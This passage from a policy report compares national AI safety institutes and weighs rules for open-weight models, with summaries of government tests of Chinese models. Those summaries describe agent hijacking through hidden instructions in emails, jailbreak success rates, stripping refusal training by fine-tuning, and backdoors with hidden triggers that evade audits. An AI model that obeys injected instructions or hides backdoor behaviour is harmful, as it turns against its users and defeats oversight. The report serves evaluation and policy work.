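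Canada's institute opened in November 2024 in the federal industry ministry, but much of its research takes place at or through the research charity CIFAR and the government's National Research Council. The Japanese Cabinet Office groups Canada with Singapore and South Korea, which use their research communities to produce practical guidance. Canada's research arrangement is similar to Singapore's, but Canada kept the institute itself in a ministry, so a minister can redirect it more directly.

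In July 2025 Canada joined the UK institute in launching the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Such research suits a body that distributes grants because much of it does not require early access to a company's newest model, but it does not help the Canadian government judge models that are about to be released.

Australia's institute is the newest of the six. The government announced it in late 2025 as part of its AI plans and placed it in the industry ministry, which makes it the closest in form to the original British institute, though it started with far less money. In QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney asked for no more than A$100 million a year. She argued that this was tiny compared with a A$735 billion federal budget and could make Australia a leader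 in a growing industry. A similar argument worked in Britain, where ministers presented testing as part of economic growth.

### The international network

The plan for a network came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists Germany and Italy among the countries that agreed to it, but neither is one of the ten members today. The United States led the launch in San Francisco in November 2024. Of the six countries compared here, only India is outside the network, although the network met there in February 2026.

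At the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a first joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. It covered academic knowledge, answers in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it should have relied on a given text. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how institutes with different methods could test the same model.

The second exercise, presented by the network in Paris in February 2025, better illustrates what small institutes can add. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked them.

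Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and were generally somewhat weaker outside English. An institute that tested only in English could therefore overestimate how safe a model was for most of the world's users. The automated grader was not reliable enough to replace people, so the institute would need native speakers to check other languages. Kenya or Singapore can supply them more easily than a larger institute in London can.

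The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led those on cybersecurity. Testing an agent is harder than grading a chatbot's answer, because a model that doesn't commit fraud may have refused to, or it may have been unable to use the software. The participants therefore focused on test methods and did not try to rank the models.

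The network's members replaced "safety" in its name with measurement, evaluation and science at their San Diego meeting in December 2025. The new name fits the joint tests fairly well, since they were mostly about method. It also suited an American administration that had removed "safety" from its own center's name. At the meeting in India two months later, the members published a document on where they agreed and disagreed about evaluation. According to J-AISI, they agreed, among other things, that every evaluation needs a clear purpose. That is a modest result after five meetings, but institutes can't compare their findings until they settle such basic points.

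The UK now coordinates the network, as J-AISI notes. Members also work in pairs. Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on October 8 and 9, 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

### Whether membership protects an institute at home

The network probably helped to create some institutes, because international meetings give officials a deadline and ministers who attend want something to announce. Canada opened its institute about a week before the San Francisco launch and South Korea about a week after it. France followed a little over two months later, before its own summit. Australia announced its institute after about a year as a member.

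There is much less evidence that network membership keeps an institute going. The best evidence comes from Japan, where officials and politicians used the size of the British and American institutes to argue for more staff, but they could have made that comparison without belonging to a network. Germany, which is a member only through the EU, decided in 2026 to establish its own institute. The industry group Bitkom says it is modeled on the British one, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Governments seem to be influenced more by a successful foreign institute than by belonging to the same network.

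The United States is the clearest case of network membership failing to protect an institute's work. It launched the network, but the White House still halted the center's published evaluations in June 2026, and the other members had no say. At most, membership makes it more embarrassing to close an institute altogether, and there is little sign that this has deterred any government.

Membership creates work. In March 2026, J-AISI had about 30 people and could not yet run its own evaluations, but five of its six teams had international coordination among their duties. Some of this work was worthwhile, because joint tests gave staff practical experience. But meetings and mapping guidelines to each other also take time that staff could spend learning to test models.

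The network also has not solved the problem of access. Its first two exercises used open-weight models, so the participants did not need a developer's permission. A small institute can learn a great deal about languages and test methods from such exercises. To get access to a closed model before release, it still has to persuade the developer and, since September 2026, perhaps the American government.

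## Rules for open weights that rely on government testing

An institute can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission only after the developer has published the weights, and by then nobody can recall them. A government that wants to stop dangerous releases and allow harmless ones has to tell them apart before release. If it can't, it has to either allow them all or ban them all.

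### The NTIA report and its three steps

The American government's most explicit plan for making this distinction came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Biden's 2023 order had asked for advice on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended against restricting such models for the time being.

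Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the NTIA looked at marginal risk. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but it didn't claim to have shown that open weights were safe. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of how models will perform.

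The advice was therefore provisional. NTIA wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later, and to prepare by collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on the results, each of which needs a different capacity.

To collect evidence, the government needs access to models and information about how companies build them. NTIA suggested encouraging standards and, where appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures, according to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Biden's order required some of these disclosures until it ended in January 2025. The US center can still download an open model on the day of its release, but it needs an agreement with the developer to get access earlier. By May 2026 it had announced no such agreement with Meta or Nvidia, two important American developers of open models.

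The second step, evaluation, needs skilled testers and a threshold set in advance, so that developers know which findings would change the policy. The center still has testers, but it has little money and has not been allowed to publish its evaluations since June 2026. The government's new reviews do little to support the policy NTIA had in mind, because they exclude open-weight models and their thresholds cover only cyber abilities.

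To act, the government needs a legal power that applies before release, and in 2024 it had no obvious one. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, and the Trump administration dropped it a few months later. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 worked only because the company could switch its models off. That month's executive order does not provide that power either, because section 3(c) bars reading its review process as a licensing power.

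### NIST's draft advice on releasing weights

A few days before the NTIA report came out, the safety institute at NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary advice for developers on how to keep people from misusing their models, for example to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The draft recommended that developers decide in advance how much misuse risk they will accept, measure a model's risk before deploying it, and deploy it only if their safeguards keep the risk within that limit.

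The draft warned that once weights are widely available, a developer has very few ways to undo the release or prevent further sharing and modification. A developer who takes this seriously would want stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a chatbot to the public. It could also run the model on its own servers first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the misuse was manageable.

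The institute published a second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. It put more emphasis on marginal risk and on open developers, who cannot monitor users or block accounts as closed developers can. The comment period ended in March.

The advice left the measuring to developers, who have an interest in finding their own models safe enough to release. A government tester could repeat the measurements and check whether a developer had tried hard enough to make the model misbehave.

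### The Action Plan and the exemption from review

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House left the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that startups can use open models without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can run them on data they can't send to an outside company, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The White House also hoped that American open models would become the standard in other countries.

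The plan gave NTIA the job of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, which is different from watching for signs that a release had become too dangerous. It asked the US center to evaluate national security risks in advanced models but did not connect the results to any decision about weights.

The administration kept this approach when it exempted open models from the reviews under its June 2026 order. The exemption covers American open models, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, and Chinese ones too, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said at a conference that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. Anthropic's chief executive,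 Dario Amodei, had asked for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

Industry support for open weights is broad. On July 24, Nvidia and Microsoft led a letter to policymakers, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Palantir and Meta also signed (Fortune, 2026). The companies conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed a ban, partly because defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models and cited their lower cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

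The US government therefore allows American developers to release any open model, however it performs in tests. A pending bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would at least give the public more information. The bill, which passed a House subcommittee on September 1, would have the Commerce Department assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks such as help with weapons, weak safeguards and threats to users' data. The department would publish the findings and compare those models with American open ones on cost and performance, according to the bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). To do this well, it would need testers who are free to publish. The bill does not require the same public assessment of risks in American open models, although an attacker could download a dangerous American model just as easily.

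### The European exemption and how a model loses it

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties, unless the models are powerful enough to pose systemic risk. A developer of a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. It is exempt from this if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A license that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, so some models that people call open get no exemption.

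A model loses the exemption if it is classed as posing systemic risk. The act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills, though a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model trained with fewer operations this way if its abilities are comparable, including after a warning from the scientific panel. The developer of a model in this class must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

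The act classifies models mainly by computing power because the Commission can check it without running the model. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, so the act relies on evaluation to correct the classification of small models that are dangerous and large ones that are harmless. Without competent testers at the AI Office, a small but dangerous open model would probably keep its exemption, and the office would struggle to rebut a developer's claim that its large model was harmless.

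Systemic-risk status does not prohibit an open release. Some of the duties fit open models badly, since securing the weights achieves little after the developer has published them. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the order would not affect copies on other people's computers. Testing by the AI Office is most useful before the weights are released, but the act doesn't require developers to wait for it.

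### How the American bills treat open developers

The FRONTIER Act, introduced as a bill in July, has no exemption for open developers. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying", or combination with other software, which clearly includes publishing weights. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on a new model that includes the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, required this report only from companies with more than $50 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act drops that minimum for the report, so a nonprofit that trained such a model would also have to publish one.

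Both texts also cover a developer that releases the weights of a model it already sells as a closed service. The release counts as a "substantial modification" if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer must then publish a new report. Under the July bill, the new under secretary could also order an extra audit of the largest developers after such a modification.

However, the report may appear at the same time as the weights. This is a minor problem for a closed model, because the developer can restrict access if readers then find a mistake in the assessment, but open weights cannot be recalled once they are released. A waiting period of even two weeks would let government testers act on the report before the weights are released.

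Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could use an emergency order to stop a planned release of weights, because an "imminent" catastrophic risk includes one that is still impending. An order would also cover versions made by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or by merging the model with another.

If the weights were already public, the order would achieve much less. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A website that kept offering the file after receiving notice might be bound. A stranger who had downloaded the weights a week earlier and worked alone probably wouldn't be, even though the order formally applies to the modified model on that person's computer.

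The bill also includes a limited version of the marginal-risk test. A danger does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. To claim this exception, a developer can point to a textbook but apparently not to another company's chatbot. NTIA's comparison was broader because it also covered what closed models already made possible. The bill's narrower test prevents developers from using one dangerous release to justify the next, but it could also lead the government to block a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have.

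The June draft's other provisions on "open source" deal mostly with ordinary software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they would pay for security work on important open-source packages and give their maintainers access to AI models that find flaws. These measures could reduce the damage a dangerous open model does, but they don't regulate its release.

### An illustration of what a test is worth

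The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that releasing any model's weights brings benefits worth 20, and that releasing a dangerous model's weights also causes harm worth 100, for a net value of -80. A government test correctly classifies 90 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of safe ones, and the government can block any model that fails.

If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, the test passes 81 of the 90 safe ones, for a gain of 81 × 20 = 1,620. It also wrongly passes one dangerous model, for a net loss of 80, which brings the total to 1,540, or 15.4 per model. Releasing all 100 would produce a benefit of 2,000 and harm of 1,000, for a net gain of 10 per model.

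| Rule | 10% of models dangerous | 30% of models dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release all | 10 | -10 |
| Ban all | 0 | 0 |
| Release those that pass the test | 15.4 | 10.2 |

A government without a test has to use one of the first two rules. In the example, its best choice changes when more than 20 percent of models are dangerous, because at 20 percent the expected harm (0.2 × 100) equals the benefit. Testing, where available, is the best rule when the dangerous share is between about 3 and 69 percent. If models become more dangerous and nobody can tell which ones, the case for a ban grows stronger, and a ban would block all the harmless models too. People who value open models therefore have a reason to want competent government testers.

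Testing helps only if it is accurate enough. If 10 percent of models are dangerous, a test that is right less than about 69 percent of the time does worse than releasing everything, because it blocks too many safe models. If 30 percent are dangerous, the test must be right about 63 percent of the time to do better than a ban. An institute with too few skilled testers could fall below these levels, and a rule that relied on its results would then be worse than no testing.

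### Testing after release

Now suppose the government tests the same models only after release, as the US center must do with many open models. It can't block anything, but it can warn hospitals and banks to fix the weaknesses that a model exploits. If a warning cuts the harm from a dangerous model by a quarter, the result is 12.25 per model when 10 percent are dangerous and -3.25 when 30 percent are. (This ignores the cost of false alarms about safe models.)

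Testing after release is worth doing, but in the more dangerous case a ban would still be better. Testing only after release may push a government toward a ban that earlier testing would have made unnecessary.

### When the result is secret

If the government can block a dangerous release, keeping test results secret doesn't by itself change the figures. Under the voluntary American reviews, the government can't block a release, and the developer decides what to do with a bad result. The developer gets much of the benefit from a release but bears only a small part of the harm, so it may release the model anyway. If all developers did so, the outcome would be the same as releasing everything. Publishing the results puts some pressure on a developer that the law does not, because customers and journalists can ask why it released a model that failed.

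Once a model's weights are public, keeping test results secret removes most of the value of testing it, because organizations such as banks cannot act on warnings they don't receive. The government could still warn a few large banks in confidence.

Legislators also need published results to choose a sensible rule. With the test in this example, 18 of every 100 models fail when 10 percent are dangerous, and 34 fail when 30 percent are. Legislators could use the number of failures to estimate the share of dangerous models and see whether it was approaching the 20 percent at which a ban becomes better than unrestricted release. When only the executive knows the count, Congress has to choose between openness and restriction partly by guessing. An institute could publish these totals without details that would help an attacker.

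### When the developer is foreign

A foreign developer can ignore both the test and the ban. Lawfare recounts that after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June, Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 by promising borderless access.

Suppose half of open models come from foreign developers who release all of them, and 30 percent of both foreign and domestic models are dangerous. If the government tests domestic models and blocks those that fail, the average net benefit is 0.1 per model. If it bans domestic open models, the average is -5, because the country loses the benefits of domestic models and still suffers harm from foreign ones. Foreign releases make testing less valuable, but they weaken the case for a domestic ban more.

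Foreign models also affect marginal risk. If attackers can already download an equally capable Chinese model, releasing a dangerous American one adds less than 100 to the harm. If it adds only 30, a ban would make sense only if more than two-thirds of models were dangerous. With 10 percent dangerous, releasing every model yields 17 per model and blocking those that fail the test yields 16.1, so requiring models to pass the test before release would do slightly more harm than good. The government would still need testers to find out whether the foreign model is that capable.

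Governments can also use trade restrictions against open models, and in July 2026 the United States and China both seemed ready to do so. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the Trump administration to put some Chinese technology companies on its trade blacklist, and reported that China was considering export restrictions on its own open models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An article in Just Security warns that blanket export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open access. It recommends deciding model by model, which requires a government to have someone who can test each model.

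Testing may also be less accurate for foreign models. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Sen. Tom Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. He warned that developers may have hidden backdoors in open-weight models and that auditing offers only limited assurance. The warning is reasonable, because a backdoor can stay inactive until the model receives a particular trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never find it. The 90 percent in the example would probably be too high for backdoors. Published results should therefore specify which dangers the testers looked for, so that companies don't mistake a good score on hacking or biology for a guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

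### Would testers become gatekeepers?

Some critics expect any government test, even a voluntary one, to turn into a permission system. Their best recent evidence involves a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June 2026, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the new model to a small group of partners, and the government approved access "customer by customer", according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. No law required OpenAI to agree. Adam Thierer raises the same concern in his objection to the later reviews.

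Such a system poses a greater risk to open developers than to closed ones. A closed developer can start with approved customers and add others later, but a developer that posts weights on a public website has no customer list. If the government insisted on knowing every user, an open release would be impossible.

Testers also have an incentive to be too cautious. Officials get blamed when a model they passed helps an attacker, but few people notice when they hold back a useful one. Suppose the testers in the example caught 99 percent of dangerous models but passed only half the safe ones. If 10 percent of models were dangerous, the result would fall from 15.4 to 8.9, which is worse than releasing everything. At that rate, even the original test would block nine safe models along with nine dangerous ones.

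Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors preserving a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely, and abandoning export controls that miss their aims. But a government that gives up on controls would still benefit from knowing which models to defend against. The gatekeeper argument mainly concerns who can stop a release and on what grounds, and it is a much weaker argument against measuring risks and publishing the results.

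American law provides some protection here. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a license to publish it. A student, Daniel Bernstein, sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. An appeals panel later found the publishing restrictions unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The rehearing was never finished because regulators had loosened the rules. SAN notes that courts have treated code as speech only in narrow circumstances, so it is uncertain whether model weights would qualify. A rule requiring government approval before publication would probably face a similar lawsuit, whereas a government report on a model does not restrict anyone's speech.

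A legislature that wants the power to block releases could limit that power in advance. It could publish the threshold, set a deadline for testers after which the developer may go ahead, and let the developer challenge a refusal in court. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act have some of these features. The current voluntary reviews have a time limit but no published threshold.

### Would the tests miss what people do to a model later?

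The other main objection is that testers examine the developer's version of the model, not the modified version an attacker uses. Another article in Just Security describes the fear among opponents of open weights that a developer's safeguards disappear once the weights are public.

One reply, in Tech Policy Press, is that fine-tuning can remove the safety features of closed models too, and that safety features shouldn't be left out just because they can be removed. Both points are right, but the developer of a closed model decides who may fine-tune it and can cut off a customer who misuses it.

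A better response is for testers to remove an open model's safeguards themselves, by retraining it to stop refusing, and measure how much it can help an attacker. The decision then depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, which are treated as temporary. This test takes more computing power and skill than asking the published version dangerous questions, so a poorly funded institute may be tempted to skip it.

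Even this test can't anticipate everything, because someone may later train the model on specialized data, connect it to better tools, or find a technique that didn't exist at the time of testing. Suppose that half of all dangerous models pass as a result, while the test remains as good as before on safe ones. It then yields 12.2 per model if 10 percent of models are dangerous and 0.6 if 30 percent are. Both results are still better than those of either blanket rule, but at 30 percent the test is only slightly better than a ban. If it missed slightly more than half of the dangerous models in that case, a ban would be better.

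The laws don't fully assign responsibility for modified versions. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power. The person who makes an open model dangerous may therefore have no duty to test it, and the original developer may never hear about the new version.

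Tech Policy Press goes further and argues that mandatory reviews mean little unless the government bans the models that fail. It acknowledges the usual objection that people copy published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users, and compares this to the argument against gun control. The comparison works better for careless or unskilled users than for foreign intelligence services. A ban could make a dangerous model harder for such users to find by keeping it off the large hosting sites and out of ordinary companies. It would do little to stop an intelligence service, which could have copied the weights on the day they were published.

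Institutes can reduce the problem by retesting important open models after release, along with their most popular modified versions, which anyone can download. Repeated tests would show whether new techniques have made an old model more dangerous, and a published warning would still give defenders time to respond. Testers would have to keep doing this for a growing list of models, because every widely used open model stays in circulation.

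## What government tests of open-weight models have found

When an institute tests a downloaded open-weight model, the developer cannot choose the tests, see the questions or withdraw the model halfway through. The US center, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running the model on its own cloud servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that the same tests might give different results on the developer's online service, where a company can add filters that a downloaded model lacks.

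The drawback is that results can come after a model's release. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and the center published its evaluation on December 12. Anyone could download the model during those five weeks.

From September 2025 to July 2026, the center published at least five reports of this kind, one jointly with the UK institute. All five are about Chinese models.

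### The first reports on DeepSeek and Kimi

The first report, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The center used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

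According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average for comparable work across 13 benchmarks.

DeepSeek did much worse on security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the center's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94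 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

These security results are more useful to a company choosing a model for customer service than to a government worried about attackers. Attackers who have the weights of any open model, Chinese or American, can remove its refusals, so they don't need a jailbreak.

The December report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's abilities, its censorship and how widely people had adopted it. CAISI also listed the scores of models it had tested earlier, including these (in percent of tasks solved):

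| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

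The center called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The September headline that DeepSeek lagged behind American models was true of the best closed ones. But the table shows that V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open model, on six of the eight benchmarks in the center's full list, losing only on the two hacking tests.

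Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the center's test, compared with 7 percent for its English answers. The center had expanded its question set since September, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. CAISI (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The center based this on item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates how able each test taker is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It works like this:

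1. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ.
2. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent.
3. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It converts abilities to a scale on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.
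4. It compares the new model's score with those of earlier American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek had a 50 percent chance of solving.

The size of the gap varied widely between benchmarks. On the science and mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek was never more than six points behind GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while the center estimated from a subset of them that DeepSeek would solve 32 percent. The gap was 34 points on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, and 33 points on a test of abstract reasoning.

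DeepSeek's technical report put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in that report, whereas the center committed to its choice of benchmarks before seeing the results. The center also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly.

The finding on cost was the opposite of September's. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The report has no security results, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weakness to hijacking.

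### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The center published its GLM-5.2 assessment despite the June 2026 halt. The assessment is dated July 8 but includes the company's market value on July 17, so staff were still working on it more than five weeks after the press reported the halt.

Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In one of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, together with the patch that fixes the flaw. It must then build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

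GLM-5.2 did far better on security than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also withstood automated attacks longer than the other open models the center tested, though not as long as the closed American models.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an attack without mentioning a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The center scored the biology responses on willingness and detail but did not check whether they were correct, so a model that confidently invented a laboratory procedure would look dangerous on this test.

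CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

Kimi K3 was an exception to the usual timing. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The American and British institutes published their joint test on July 23, before the weights were due. They could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

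Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack in the test, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in.

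The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. Still, companies had this warning four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, whereas the warnings about earlier models came weeks after anyone could download them.

### How far open models lag behind

The UK institute's July 2026 study was its first public analysis of the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. The gap matters because once a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, companies have until an open model can do the same to fix the weaknesses the attack exploits.

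The testers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of cybersecurity, and eight would usually require an expert with at least ten years of experience. The testers also had the models attack simulated networks, including the one later used for Kimi K3, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

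On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the network tests, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the network results are weaker evidence, because they come from fewer tests and a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

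The study's headline lag of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated networks, DeepSeek did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. By that measure, DeepSeek was more than seven months behind.

The institute warned readers not to extend the results to other abilities, since it had tested only hacking. It also did not claim that open models would soon match the large jumps it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

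Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measured general ability instead. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models since January had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its previous estimate was three months and about 7 points, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025, while the UK institute found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Both can be right because the two organizations measured different abilities, and Epoch AI published its estimate before GLM-5.2 came out.

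| Source | Open model | What the test measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
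| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Almost 7 |

The first and third rows are not strictly comparable, because the center's July report left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas. The conversion to months is also rough. Epoch's uncertainty range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159 points, includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. These tests are not precise enough for a legislature to write "six months behind" into a rule.

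### Safeguards that survive modification

When someone runs an open model privately, the main safeguard left is refusal training, which the UK institute considers easy for anyone with the weights to reverse. When the institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts, so the testers did not need to reverse the training.

The institute has therefore also studied how to build models that are hard to make dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK institute and elsewhere, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To imitate an attacker, they trained the finished models on biological threats.

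The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier methods, which tried to suppress the knowledge after training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it, so filtering does little against an attacker who already has the right documents.

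The models in the study were also small. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because finding and repairing software flaws well requires much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

The institute has since described the open problems in managing the risks of open weights, along with methods that developers could use in training, safeguards, audits and access. AISI wrote in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Developers also have to choose to use these methods. They filter data before training, so an institute that finds a problem in a published model cannot add filtering afterwards.

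### Did the American reports serve trade policy?

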